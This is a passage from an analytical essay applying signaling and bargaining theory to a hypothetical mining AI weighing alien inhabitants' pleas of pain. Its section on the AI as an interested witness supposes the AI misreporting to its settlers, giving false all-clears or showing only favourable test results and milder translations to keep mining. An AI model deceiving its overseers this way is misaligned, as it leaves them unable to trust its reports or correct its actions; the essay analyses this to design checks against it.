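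Both reports exaggerate the damage equally, but only the second is correct about the suffering. An AI that examined the inhabitants' wounds would find no difference between the valleys. If it treated everything above 0.4 as exaggeration, it would leave the second valley's inhabitants in much more pain than it realized. This history is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that any animal's pain became stronger because stronger pain won more help. But it shows that a signal can be dishonest in the biologists' sense and still be a truthful report of suffering.

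### When only real pain is convincing

A receiver that demands better proof may cause real suffering. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that, over evolutionary time, the obvious way to act reliably as if one has a long-term memory is to have one. More generally, if receivers become better at detecting mimics, a mimic may have to acquire the feature it imitates. Their argument is about consciousness and the abilities that support it, but similar reasoning applies to pain. If the AI accepts only displays that are very hard to fake, being in pain may be the easiest way to produce one.

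In the earlier example of a display in several channels, faking all the signs cost an unhurt inhabitant 0.37, which was enough to prevent a lie that would gain 0.3. Now suppose the inhabitants can eat a root that causes a week of real agony. The agony produces every sign and costs them 0.2 in total. They would have a net gain of 0.1, so they eat the root.

If the mining hurts the inhabitants of 300 of 1,000 such planets, the AI's demand for proof gives the inhabitants of the other 700 a reason to hurt themselves. If they all do, 700 more populations suffer, and the AI receives 1,000 displays produced by real pain. It still estimates a 30% chance that the mining hurts any particular sender, just as it would if they had all sent a recorded plea.

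Demanding signs of even worse pain would deter unhurt inhabitants once producing the signs cost more than 0.3. But inhabitants whom the mining really hurts would have to add to their pain to be believed if it fell short of the new standard. Hunger strikes are a partial human parallel. The strikers' suffering is real, and they often take it on because others have ignored their words.

Natural selection could produce the same result without anyone deciding to eat a root. If only young in real pain received help, those that felt pain more readily would receive more help, and over many generations the same injuries would come to hurt more. Nobody has shown that this has happened in any species.

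An AI that tests pleas should therefore count any pain its tests cause as a harm of testing. It should also ask what caused the pain, because the inhabitants could really be suffering from something other than the mining. A party with an unrelated goal could even create sufferers to use as leverage in bargaining.

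## Bargaining with an expanding AI

The AI is unsure whether the inhabitants are telling the truth about their pain, and they do not know what it will do with the information. The AI might stop the machines, ignore their pain, or learn how to threaten them. What they expect to gain by reporting pain depends on which kind of AI they think they face.

| Kind of AI | What it does when it learns of pain | What helps the inhabitants | What their silence may mean |
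|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | Closes more mines the worse the pain is | Exaggerating the pain | They are unhurt |
| Indifferent, but open to bargaining | Takes less land, but only if the pain makes them readier to fight | Overstating their readiness to fight | They think pain is beside the point |
| Exploitative | Threatens to make the dust worse unless they work for it | Hiding the pain | They are afraid |

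No single message suits all three. A plea that would move a compassionate AI also tells an exploitative one which threat will work.

### Why silence is weak evidence of well-being

Suppose a compassionate AI would grant sufferers relief worth 0.8, as in the burnt-harvest example, while an exploitative one would use news of their pain to extract concessions that leave them worse off by 2. Sufferers can then expect to gain by pleading only if they think the chance that the AI is exploitative is below about 29%.

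Silence is poor evidence of well-being when many sufferers are too afraid to plead, and it can even be evidence of suffering if pleading takes no effort or resources. An exploitative AI's threat to raise more dust frightens only populations that dust hurts, so the others have no reason to stay silent. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 planets have suffering inhabitants. If half of the suffering populations stay silent and 90% of the others plead, 150 of the 220 silent populations are suffering (68%), compared with only 19% of those that plead.

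Even if the inhabitants trust the AI, they may have a reason to stay quiet, because others could be listening. Kent points out that a cautious species might destroy a noisy neighbor to avoid drawing predators to the area. He suggests that the possible gains from advertising one's existence may not justify the risk of extinction, unless the situation is already desperate. Gruber (2025), in *Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index*, similarly argues that humans should send an opening message to an alien craft only under an existential threat, because the message could come across as distress, weakness or naivety. A species that followed this advice would stay silent through years of pain that didn't threaten its survival.

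### Deals that both sides would prefer to a fight

An indifferent AI may still have to bargain, because the inhabitants can sabotage the mines. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational states go to war when war destroys some of what they are fighting over. In his example, two parties must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

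Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why two sides might miss a deal that both prefer to fighting. Each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the deal. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks that payments or concessions on other issues could usually settle those.

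On the planet, the private information could be whether the inhabitants are in pain. Suppose the ore-bearing land is worth 100 and the AI demands a share that the inhabitants must either accept or fight over. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning all the land, and the AI loses 20 from the fighting whoever wins. Relative to what is at stake, unhurt inhabitants also lose 20 from the fighting, but sufferers lose only 5, because they have much more to gain from land without machines. The unhurt will therefore accept any demand up to 70, which leaves them the 30 they would expect from a war. Sufferers will accept no more than 55.

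If the AI demands 55, it gets 55 every time. If it demands 70, it gets 70 on the 70% of planets where nobody is hurt and fights a war worth 30 to it on the others, which averages 58. So it demands 70, and the inhabitants fight on exactly the planets where the mining hurts them. Each war leaves the AI 25 worse off than if it had demanded 55.

Sufferers can't prevent the war by explaining how much the mining hurts, because the unhurt would gain 15 by saying the same thing. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, an announcement that doesn't itself affect what either side gains or loses changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, unless the side making the demand chooses it at random. His example is the crisis of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect,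 because German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to give it whether or not it would fight, and their secretary of state had already predicted some bluster.

A state that wants to be believed has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops. Fearon notes that such acts often create a real risk of war. An indifferent AI might therefore learn how badly the mining hurts the inhabitants only from how much sabotage they are willing to attempt.

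Trust can fail even if neither side is hiding anything. Suppose the planet yields 1 a year to whoever controls it, and each year's yield counts 90% as much as the previous year's, so permanent control is worth 10. A war would cost the inhabitants 1. This year they have an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to them. By next year the AI will have built more machines and their chance will be one in ten, so a war will be worth nothing to them. The AI will then be able to take everything without a fight, so the best offer they can rely on now is the whole planet for one year. That is worth 1, less than the 4 they expect from war, so they attack now.

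Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, but the inhabitants can't accept it because the AI will have no reason to honor it next year. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to states on Earth and argues that pre-emptive war becomes a significant risk as one of them approaches superintelligence.

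If the inhabitants' bargaining power is about to disappear, they also have strong reason to make their most alarming claims now and little reason to protect a reputation for accuracy. A possible remedy comes from Fearon's model, in which a rising power can gain by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, since that may spare it an attack. The AI could, for example, give the inhabitants control of the only launch site or build its factories where the inhabitants could disable them.

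### The AI's own problem of being believed

A compassionate AI would want the inhabitants to know it is compassionate, but an exploitative one would claim the same. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes this point about companies that develop AI, whose declarations of ethical commitment cannot show ethical intent by themselves because they have to fit with how the companies behave. She adds that companies don't choose which of their actions others will treat as signals. The inhabitants may learn more from whether the machines slowed down near villages before anyone complained than from anything the AI transmits.

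Kydd, another political scientist, has studied which actions reassure a suspicious party. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests a version of the model that Kydd published in 2005. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate, first in a round with reduced stakes and then in one with full stakes. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type.

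| Outcome for a player | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a benign player will cooperate at full stakes only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be benign. If trust is lower, the players must build it in the opening round. The stakes in that round must be high enough that a hostile player would rather exploit the other at once than behave well and wait for the larger prize, but low enough that a benign player will risk being exploited. If *t* is the chance that the other player is benign, the opening stakes must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the full stakes.

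| Initial trust, *t* | Smallest first step that convinces | Largest first step a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 150% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.04% |

On the planet, the AI might cooperate by giving the inhabitants the power to switch off its machines in some valleys, and the inhabitants might cooperate by ending the sabotage there. If each side thinks the other is 20% likely to be benign, the valleys must make up between 40% and 67% of the value of the final settlement. Switching off one mine in a hundred wouldn't show that the AI is benign, because an exploitative AI would also give up one mine to get the other ninety-nine later.

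Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at first. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of the game, moderate opening stakes helped benign players recognize each other, as the model predicts. But the players cooperated much less than predicted, and low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder. One reason may be that the range of suitable first steps shrinks as trust falls, as the table shows. At 10% trust, a step that is slightly too small is unconvincing and one that is slightly too large is too risky, and the two sides would have to agree on the right size without trusting each other. The AI and the inhabitants would also have to agree on how much each valley is worth.

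Successful reassurance would make the inhabitants' pleas more informative. In the example where pleading was free, fear silenced only sufferers, so removing it would add only true pleas. If all 300 suffering populations plead, along with 630 of the unhurt ones, the chance that a pleading population is suffering rises from 19% to 32%, and silence once again indicates that nobody is hurt.

### When silence would give the unhurt away

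Silence would be much more informative if the inhabitants could prove how badly the mining hurts them. Suppose the severity of the harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the AI gives help equal to the severity it expects. Giving proof takes no effort or resources, and the AI knows that everyone has it. If nobody offered proof, the AI would expect a severity of 50, so everyone above 50 would gain by offering it. Once they do, the inhabitants who stay silent have severities from 0 to 50, and the AI expects 25 from them. Those above 25 then offer proof, and the AI's estimate for the rest falls to 12.5, then to about 6, then to about 3. In the end, only inhabitants who aren't hurt at all have nothing to gain by offering proof.

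Economists call this unraveling. Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, writing about sellers and buyers. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavorable. For inhabitants who want help, the unfavorable information is that they are in good health.

According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, the result requires that disclosure does not harm the sender and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. If giving proof is as bad for the inhabitants as losing 10 units of help, only those with a severity above 20 will offer it, and the AI will treat those who stay silent as having a severity of 10. If the loss is 30 units, everyone below 60 stays silent. If it is 50 or more, nobody offers proof, even those in the worst agony.

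Now suppose proof is free but half of the communities have no way to obtain it, perhaps because they lack doctors. The AI can't tell whether a silent community is suffering little or is unable to prove its suffering. It will treat silence as a severity of about 41, and communities that can get proof will use it only if their severity is above that. A community at 90 with no doctors therefore gets the same help as a community at 10 that has excellent doctors and stays silent.

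Felt pain is the extreme case, since nobody can yet prove it. Unraveling could work at most for damage, such as the amount of dust in the lungs. If an AI had invited everyone to submit lung scans and supplied the scanners, it could reasonably infer from someone's silence that their lungs were clean, but it could infer little about severe pain that leaves no trace in the lungs.

Proving a claim can also reveal information that helps an opponent. Fearon describes how, before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked immediately. Japan might have gained better terms by correcting Russia's view, but Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have endangered the plan. Similarly, an inspector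 who came to examine the inhabitants' lungs would also see their tunnels and their stores of explosives.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies receivers who use what they learn to offer the sender the worst deal it will accept. Senders may then not want the receiver to know the truth, and being able to disclose evidence can leave them worse off. The indifferent AI that demands a share of the ore land is such a receiver. If sufferers proved their pain, it would lower its demand from 70 to 55 and leave them with 45, exactly what a war was worth to them. The AI would avoid a war, but the sufferers would gain nothing from the proof.

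Uncertainty about the audience can have a similar effect. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that firms may stay silent if they dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be compassionate or exploitative. If the inhabitants prove a severity of 90, their treatment is worth 90 to them with a compassionate AI and 10 with an exploitative one. If they prove a severity of 10, these values are reversed. If very high and very low severities are equally common among the silent, either kind of AI assumes an average severity of 50, so silence is worth 50 to the inhabitants with either. Inhabitants who dislike risk will therefore stay silent, and those with the most extreme severities have the strongest reason to do so.

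*Silence is Safest* (2018), a post by Bond and Zeng on CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites findings that fit this pattern. Top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't disclose them. Both might also stay silent because everyone already knows how good they are, but that explanation wouldn't apply to an unknown species. Inhabitants in the worst agony can be the first to stay silent if they fear the wrong audience, whereas unraveling predicts they would be the first to report.

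Receivers also misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld the rest, but many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An AI with the same weakness would give too much help to silent communities that could have proved how badly they were hurt but chose not to. It would seldom get feedback, because it would rarely learn how much a silent community had suffered.

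Attaching conditions to proof can make it safer to offer. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2022), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study computer agents that can commit to revealing private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment of its own. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

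Suppose the sufferers in the ore example offer to show their lung scans to an AI that has bound itself to demand only 45 from anyone whose scans are bad. The sufferers would keep 55 instead of the 45 a war was worth to them, and the AI would get 45 instead of 30. This works only if the inhabitants can check the AI's commitment. Two programs that can read each other's code might be able to check it, but farmers who have never seen the AI's code could not. The farmers might, however, trust a sealed machine of their own that releases the scans only after the AI has handed over the launch site.

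### What an audit can deter

Inspection works best if the AI chooses what to inspect. If the dust has hurt people in 10 of a village's 100 houses and the villagers choose which 10 the inspectors enter, the inspectors will find injuries in every one. If the AI picks 10 houses at random, they will find injuries in about one.

Inspecting every claim would take a lot of resources, so suppose the AI checks one in ten. A false claim gains a community 10 units of help, which the community must return if caught. Lying is still worthwhile because it gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average. An additional penalty of *P* reduces this average by 0.1 × *P*, so the AI deters the lie only if *P* is more than 90, nine times what the liar hoped to gain.

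A poor species may not have 90 units to lose. If everything it owns is worth 40, the AI has to check more than one in five of its claims. If it owns 10, the AI has to check more than half, and if it owns nothing, the AI has to check every claim. The AI could instead reward communities whose claims pass an inspection, but if it inspected one claim in ten, the reward would also have to exceed 90. The AI would then give honest communities an average of more than 9 units each on top of the help they needed.

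The AI also might not impose a penalty of 90. If the settlers count the inhabitants' losses at half the weight of their own, ruining a community is as bad for them as losing 45 themselves, and the punishment would not undo the lie. Inhabitants who knew the settlers were kind would expect them to relent. Like any penalty, this one would also sometimes fall on honest communities, and it would deter only lies about visible damage, not lies about pain.

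### Leverage through suffering

Inhabitants can also put pressure on the AI without lying. Suppose the AI knows that the mining doesn't hurt a particular community, which just wants its land back. In the burnt-harvest example, granting the request would be a net loss of 0.05 to the settlers. The community announces that its members will starve themselves until the machines leave. The fast would do them 0.2 units of harm, which the settlers count at half weight, as 0.1. Refusing would now be worse for the settlers than granting the request, so the AI gives in.

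The fast signals how much the strikers want the land, since people who wanted it less wouldn't starve for it. It doesn't show that the dust hurts them, because a community could fast just as long to save its sacred ground. The fast also puts pressure on the AI by creating a harm that will end only if the AI consents. An indifferent AI would learn something from the fast but feel no pressure to consent. So the more compassionate the AI is, the more it can lose to inhabitants who are willing to hurt themselves.

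A refusal might end the fast, since continuing would then hurt the strikers for nothing. But Fearon notes that small nations, such as the Finns and the Chechens, sometimes fight losing wars against large ones to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. A community that expected further disputes with the AI could keep fasting for the same reason. The AI also has a reputation to consider, since conceding in one dispute could invite demands in others. Fearon reports that some explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam by a fear of this.

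The fasters hurt only themselves, but a party with the right technology could create new beings who suffer terribly and offer to end their pain if the AI withdraws from the planet. The beings would be telling the truth about their suffering, and they would pass every test for honesty and, if the AI ever had one, a test for felt pain. Signaling theory offers no protection here, because rewarding even true reports of suffering encourages others to cause more of it.

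Suppose each group of created beings undergoes 2 units of suffering if the AI gives in quickly and 10 if it refuses. If the AI is known to give in, the 700 unhurt populations all have a reason to create such beings, and if they all do, the total is 1,400 units of suffering. If it is known to refuse, perhaps 20 populations will try anyway, out of spite or in the hope that it will relent, and the total is 200. Refusing causes less suffering as long as fewer than 140 populations try. But once the beings exist, giving in reduces their suffering from 10 to 2, so a compassionate AI will be tempted to give in, and populations that expect it to do so will create the beings.

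Ignoring all pleas would be a bad way to solve this problem, because it would also abandon the victims of the mining. If everyone knew that the AI never responded to suffering, the dust would still hurt people near the mines, but nobody would have a reason to create beings in order to hurt them. The AI can therefore stop harm that its own machines cause without encouraging anyone to produce more. It could also offer the created beings rescue or medicine while refusing to give up the planet. That would help them without giving their makers what they wanted, provided that the makers let the rescuers in.

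Borderline cases are harder. People whom the dust really hurts may go on hunger strike because the AI has ignored their complaints. They are using their hunger as leverage, but not the pain that led to it. The AI can respond to what it knows about the dust without using the length of the fast to measure the harm.

### The AI as an interested witness

The settlers may still be light-years away, and they know about the inhabitants only through the AI. If it reports that the inhabitants feel nothing, that report is also a signal, and the AI may gain by continuing to expand. It might have its own goals that require metal, or its makers might have rewarded it for the amount it mined. The settlers should ask how often they would receive this report if it were false, as the AI does with a plea.

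Suppose the AI gives the all-clear on all 700 planets where the mining hurts nobody and on half of the 300 where it causes suffering. An all-clear then lowers the settlers' estimate of the chance of suffering only from 30% to about 18%. The settlers can put far more trust in a report that the inhabitants are suffering, because it works against the AI's interest in the metal. Rosenstock warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended, since doubting the signal then sounds like an accusation of bad faith. The settlers can discount the all-clear without believing that the AI is lying.

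The AI could mislead the settlers without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender that starts out uninformed, privately chooses which experiments to run, and then decides which results to show. Suppose each test for pain independently misses real pain 20% of the time. An AI that ran ten tests on inhabitants in agony would have an 89% chance of getting at least one negative result, and it could send the settlers only that genuine result.

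The settlers can defend themselves with the unraveling argument, which applies better to the AI than to the inhabitants. The AI can easily send recordings, test results and undecoded messages, and the settlers know it has them. If it sends only a summary, they should assume the rest looks worse. The argument fails if the AI never collected the evidence, because then it has nothing to withhold. So before the machines land, the settlers should specify which tests the AI must run and require it to keep every result.

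The settlers would also need the original messages, because the AI is the translator. Its decoder determines whether they read "agony" or "discomfort", and if it was trained alongside a mining operation, it might tend to produce the milder word even if no one planned it. A second translator that gains nothing from the metal could check the word choice. But the settlers might not want that check, because they hope to live off the metal.

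## What to do with a report that cannot be checked

The settlers will still have some doubt no matter how carefully they weigh a plea, and they must either run the machines or leave them idle while they decide. They therefore need a rule for acting on the probability that the reported suffering is real.

### One decision and a standing policy

The basic rule is to help when the probability of suffering, multiplied by the value of relief, exceeds the value of what is given up to help. Suppose the settlers value relief for a suffering population at 4 and the metal they would lose at 1, and ignore what unhurt inhabitants would gain from having their land back. Closing the mine is then worthwhile if the chance of suffering is above 25%. Estimates of that chance must account for doubts about whether the inhabitants are conscious and feel the harm, as well as doubts about their honesty. The rule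 already favors the sender, because at 25% the AI closes three mines needlessly for every one where it ends real suffering.

The rule works for a plea that nobody else will ever hear about. But if others learn that pleading brings help, the AI's answer affects who pleads next. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 populations are suffering and all 100 report it. The table shows how the value of helping everyone who reports suffering depends on how many of the other 900 also report it.

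| Unhurt populations that report | Reports received | Chance that a reporter is suffering | Net gain from helping every reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 69% | 255 |
| 20% | 280 | 36% | 120 |
| One third | 400 | 25% | 0 |
| Half | 550 | 18% | −150 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | −600 |

Suppose 5% of the populations that are not suffering falsely report suffering in the first year, and this share doubles each year as news of the AI's help spreads. If the AI judges each year's reports by the previous year's share, in the fourth year it will help everyone who reports, estimating that 36% of them are suffering when the true figure is 22%. In the fifth year it will stop helping, and the 100 populations that reported truthfully will get nothing. This happens even though the AI follows its rule every year, because its help encourages the false reports that make the evidence unreliable.

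The AI could avoid this by basing help on something other than reports, such as its own measurements of dust, but then it would have to know what hurts the inhabitants. Or it could keep listening to reports but change what the inhabitants receive when a report succeeds.

### Help that only a sufferer wants

Governments have a similar problem with welfare payments, because they can't see who is in need. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call people who pose as needy "impostors" and look for forms of help that impostors don't want. In one of their examples, a government pays $5,000 to everyone who reports an income of $1,000. The poor spend $2,000 of the resulting $6,000 on basic housing. Impostors secretly earn another $9,000 and live somewhere better. If the government instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of basic housing,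 the poor are no worse off, but the impostors get housing they value at less than $2,000.

Restrictions on help can even benefit the people they restrict. In another of their examples, one worker earns twice as much as another for the same effort, and the government can see incomes but not abilities. If it lets the less able worker earn as much as she likes, it can give her at most 1.25 before the abler worker would rather work less and collect the payment too. Requiring her to earn less than she would choose makes posing as her less attractive, so the government can give her 1.575, which more than makes up for the restriction.

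Suppose the planet's inhabitants say that the hum of the drills hurts them. The AI could offer to retune the drills to a frequency they can't feel. Suppose retuning is worth 3 to each suffering population, since some pain would remain, and nothing to populations that only want their land. It also slows the drilling, and the settlers lose 0.45 per population as a result. If only the 100 suffering populations ask for it, the net gain is 100 × (3 − 0.45) = 255. Closing mines on request gains the same amount if 5% of the unhurt populations lie, but retuning keeps its value even if more of them would be willing to lie.

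Moving the mine to a similar site downwind is a less effective way to separate honest senders from dishonest ones. The inhabitants as a whole gain no land, but the village beside the old pit gets its fields back, so it has a reason to request the move whether or not the dust hurts anyone. Even retuning would attract false requests from inhabitants who want to slow the settlers down. Others might accept it, report that the pain continues, and use its failure to argue for closing the mine.

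The AI shouldn't assume that a complaint is false because it continues after the remedy. If the inhabitants blame the hum for pain that comes from the shaking ground, retuning won't relieve it, and honest sufferers will look like impostors. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a similar rule that failed a real sufferer. Medicaid, the American health program for the poor, would pay for the care of a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in the hospital, though she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser still think the requirement may be efficient on average, since most very sick patients would choose the hospital anyway.

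Evidence from Medicaid suggests that restricted help can be worth its drawbacks. Lieber and Lockwood (2019), in *Targeting with In-kind Transfers*, used randomized experiments to compare home care with more flexible benefits. Recipients valued the benefit much less when it came as care, but the people who took it up were sicker and had fewer relatives or friends to look after them. Under a wide range of assumptions, the better targeting outweighed the loss in value.

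### What animals will pay to get

Animals can't describe what they want, so biologists have offered them choices. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Marian Dawkins let hens choose between places to live. The hens showed no preference between a commercial battery cage and a large pen, but clearly preferred an outdoor run to the cage. Their previous experience strongly affected the choice. An inhabitant who had grown up beside the drills might also choose to stay there, and the AI would be wrong to conclude from this that the noise was harmless.

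Dawkins also tested how strongly the hens wanted the run by making them choose between it and food or companions. In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), she argues that how much an animal will do or give up to reach or escape a situation indicates how it feels about it. If an animal keeps working for something as the work gets harder, which economists call inelastic demand, depriving the animal of it very probably causes suffering.

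Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied this idea to 16 farm-raised mink. According to a draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each mink lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone, and each of the others held a pool of water, a raised platform, new objects, a second nest, toys or a tunnel. The researchers put weights of up to 1.25 kilograms on the entrance doors and recorded every visit. The mink valued the pool most on all four measures, which included the greatest weight they would push and how little their visits fell as the doors got heavier. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, they pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the next most popular compartment, the nest.

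The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for a day. The stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose by about 34% when they couldn't reach the pool and by 50% when they had no food, but did not rise when they lost the nest or the empty compartment. The cortisol results are weaker evidence than the door results, because cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most after losing the pool also became the most active.

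The mink's choices were cues, since the mink weren't trying to get the fur industry to install pools. Even a mink that understood the experiment would have had no reason to push a heavy door for something it didn't want, because pushing got it only what was behind the door.

The AI could run a similar test by building a soundproof shelter a mile from each village. Families that sleep there lose an hour of work each day. If the shelters near the mines fill up and those elsewhere stay empty, the hum probably bothers people. The AI should also build shelters without soundproofing, like the mink's empty compartment, to check whether families come for the company rather than the quiet. But if it announces that it will close any mine whose shelter fills up, unhurt families who want their land back will walk the mile too. Choosing the shelter is then a signal, because it brings a benefit beyond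 the shelter itself. The AI could avoid this by not telling the families it is watching, or by giving them nothing but the shelter.

A choice is weaker evidence still when the chooser gives up nothing real. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* (2025) compares experiments on hermit crabs with a text-based game for language models. The crabs endured stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. In the game, researchers told nine models that some high-scoring options would cause them pain. Some of the models gave up points to avoid it, especially when the researchers described the pain as more intense, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro always put avoiding pain ahead of scoring. But the models only read the word "pain", whereas the crabs received real shocks. Birch, one of the researchers, told the magazine that they can't yet know why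 the models behaved as they did. If the AI asked the inhabitants how many tons of grain they would give up for silence, they could invent an answer as easily as the original plea.

Choices that require an animal to work or give something up show what it wants, but it could want something without feeling anything. Dawkins (2012), in *What Do Animals Want?*, recommends setting that problem aside. She thinks consciousness is still too hard to prove, and that animals would be better off if people based decisions on whether the animals are healthy and have what they want. The AI could use the same standard and stop the drills wherever inhabitants fall sick or make great efforts to escape. But settlers who would give up metal only to prevent felt suffering might reasonably object.

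### Objections to demanding proof

Economists use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for help and that benefits nobody else. In their introduction to a set of papers on the ethics of ordeals, Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in health care. The burnt harvest is also an ordeal in this sense. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that ordeals can work because people with little to gain won't bear the burden.

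The first objection is that an ordeal destroys some of the welfare it is meant to protect, as the fires did in the Sidney game. Demanding a smaller ordeal in return for less relief doesn't necessarily help. Frankel and Kartik find that, in their main model, the share of the gain that senders waste doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In a common special case it is *β*/(*β* + *σ*), where *β* measures how steeply the reward rises with the sender's hidden state and *σ* how steeply the burden of signaling falls. In the textbook case, both equal 1 and senders waste half of what they gain. If *σ* is 3 instead, they waste a quarter. An AI that must demand proof should therefore look for a test that is much easier for those in greater need.

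Ordeals also exclude those who can't undergo them. A community close to famine can't burn its grain, a sick one can't march to the AI's landing site, and animals that graze near the mine can't do anything the AI would recognize as proof. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Ordeals in Health Care*, an announcement for a Harvard workshop, raises the question of whether ordeals deter patients with acute needs and fall hardest on disadvantaged groups.

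The effect can be large. Suppose that 40 of the 100 suffering populations are too poor or weak to give proof, and that each of the other 60 would lose something the settlers count as 0.5 by giving it. Even if no impostor gets through, demanding proof gains 60 × (4 − 1 − 0.5) = 150. Accepting unsupported reports gains more unless at least 150 of the 900 unhurt populations (one in six) would lie. The populations that cannot give proof may also be the ones in the worst pain.

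If the AI believed only inhabitants who fasted to the point of collapse, it would cause the kind of suffering it wants to prevent, whether or not their reports were true. Unlike people who apply for welfare, the inhabitants are asking the AI to stop injuring them, not to give them something. It would usually be unfair for a factory owner whose smoke may be making the neighbors ill to require them to harm themselves further before he checks his chimneys. The AI should therefore bear as much of the burden of proof as it can, for example by building the shelters and running the drills at a different pitch.

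### Objections to believing everyone

Believing every plea also harms people. If half of the unhurt populations report suffering and the AI closes every mine, the settlers lose metal worth 450 for the sake of inhabitants who weren't suffering. That metal might have gone into hospitals or air filters for people who never agreed to the policy.

False reports can also harm genuine sufferers. Suppose the settlers can close only 200 mines. If 5% of the unhurt populations falsely report suffering, there are 145 claims and every suffering population gets help. If half do, there are 550 claims, and an AI that can't tell true claims from false ones will help only about 36 of the 100 suffering populations. Settlers who later discover the fraud may also stop listening to any reports.

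McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, makes a similar point about artificial systems that might be conscious. Treating them as conscious when they aren't wastes resources that could have protected beings that do feel. Restricting their development could also deprive many people of the benefits.

### Precaution when both errors do harm

Many philosophers recommend caution when it is uncertain whether a being can suffer. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, argues that decision makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that a being felt nothing. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after brain inflammation. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, but she later described how frightening and painful her treatment had been. Birch proposes that if an unresponsive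 patient shows what would count as a sign of pain in a conscious person, doctors should treat it as pain and relieve it.

That rule suits hospitals because it gives nobody a reason to pretend. An unconscious patient gains nothing from a painkiller, and treating one patient doesn't make the next more likely to grimace. The AI can't simply copy the rule, because the inhabitants can hear what happened to their neighbors. It comes closest to following the rule when it offers something only a sufferer would want, like the retuned drills.

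For policy in general, Birch asks whether a being is a "sentience candidate". This means that there is a realistic possibility of feeling which it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks and design precautions. If so, he thinks it is negligent not to consider precautions, but they must be proportionate. He proposes four tests:

- *Permissibility in principle:* the measure must be compatible with the community's basic values and with absolute rights, such as freedom from torture. A demand that inhabitants prove their pain by enduring more of it might well fail.
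- *Adequacy:* the measure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
- *Reasonable necessity:* it must not impose burdens beyond what adequacy requires. If retuning the drills is enough, closing the mine is excessive.
- *Consistency:* it must fit with how the community treats similar risks, and it must not create a new danger as bad as the first. Closing the only mine that supplies parts for the settlers' air filters could fail this test.

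Birch would have experts decide whether a being is a sentience candidate, and a random sample of at least 150 citizens judge whether a response is proportionate. He argues that how much risk to accept is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. The settlers could convene such a panel before the AI leaves. But the inhabitants would not be on it, and the settlers would be judging a risk that others bear and they benefit from.

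The table applies the test of reasonable necessity to the drills. The numbers are invented, apart from those that the earlier examples already used.

| Measure | Value to a suffering population | Settlers' loss | Best choice if the chance of suffering is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0 | Below 5% |
| Drill only by day | 1 | 0.05 | 5% to 20% |
| Retune the drills | 3 | 0.45 | 20% to 55% |
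| Close the mine | 4 | 1 | Above 55% |

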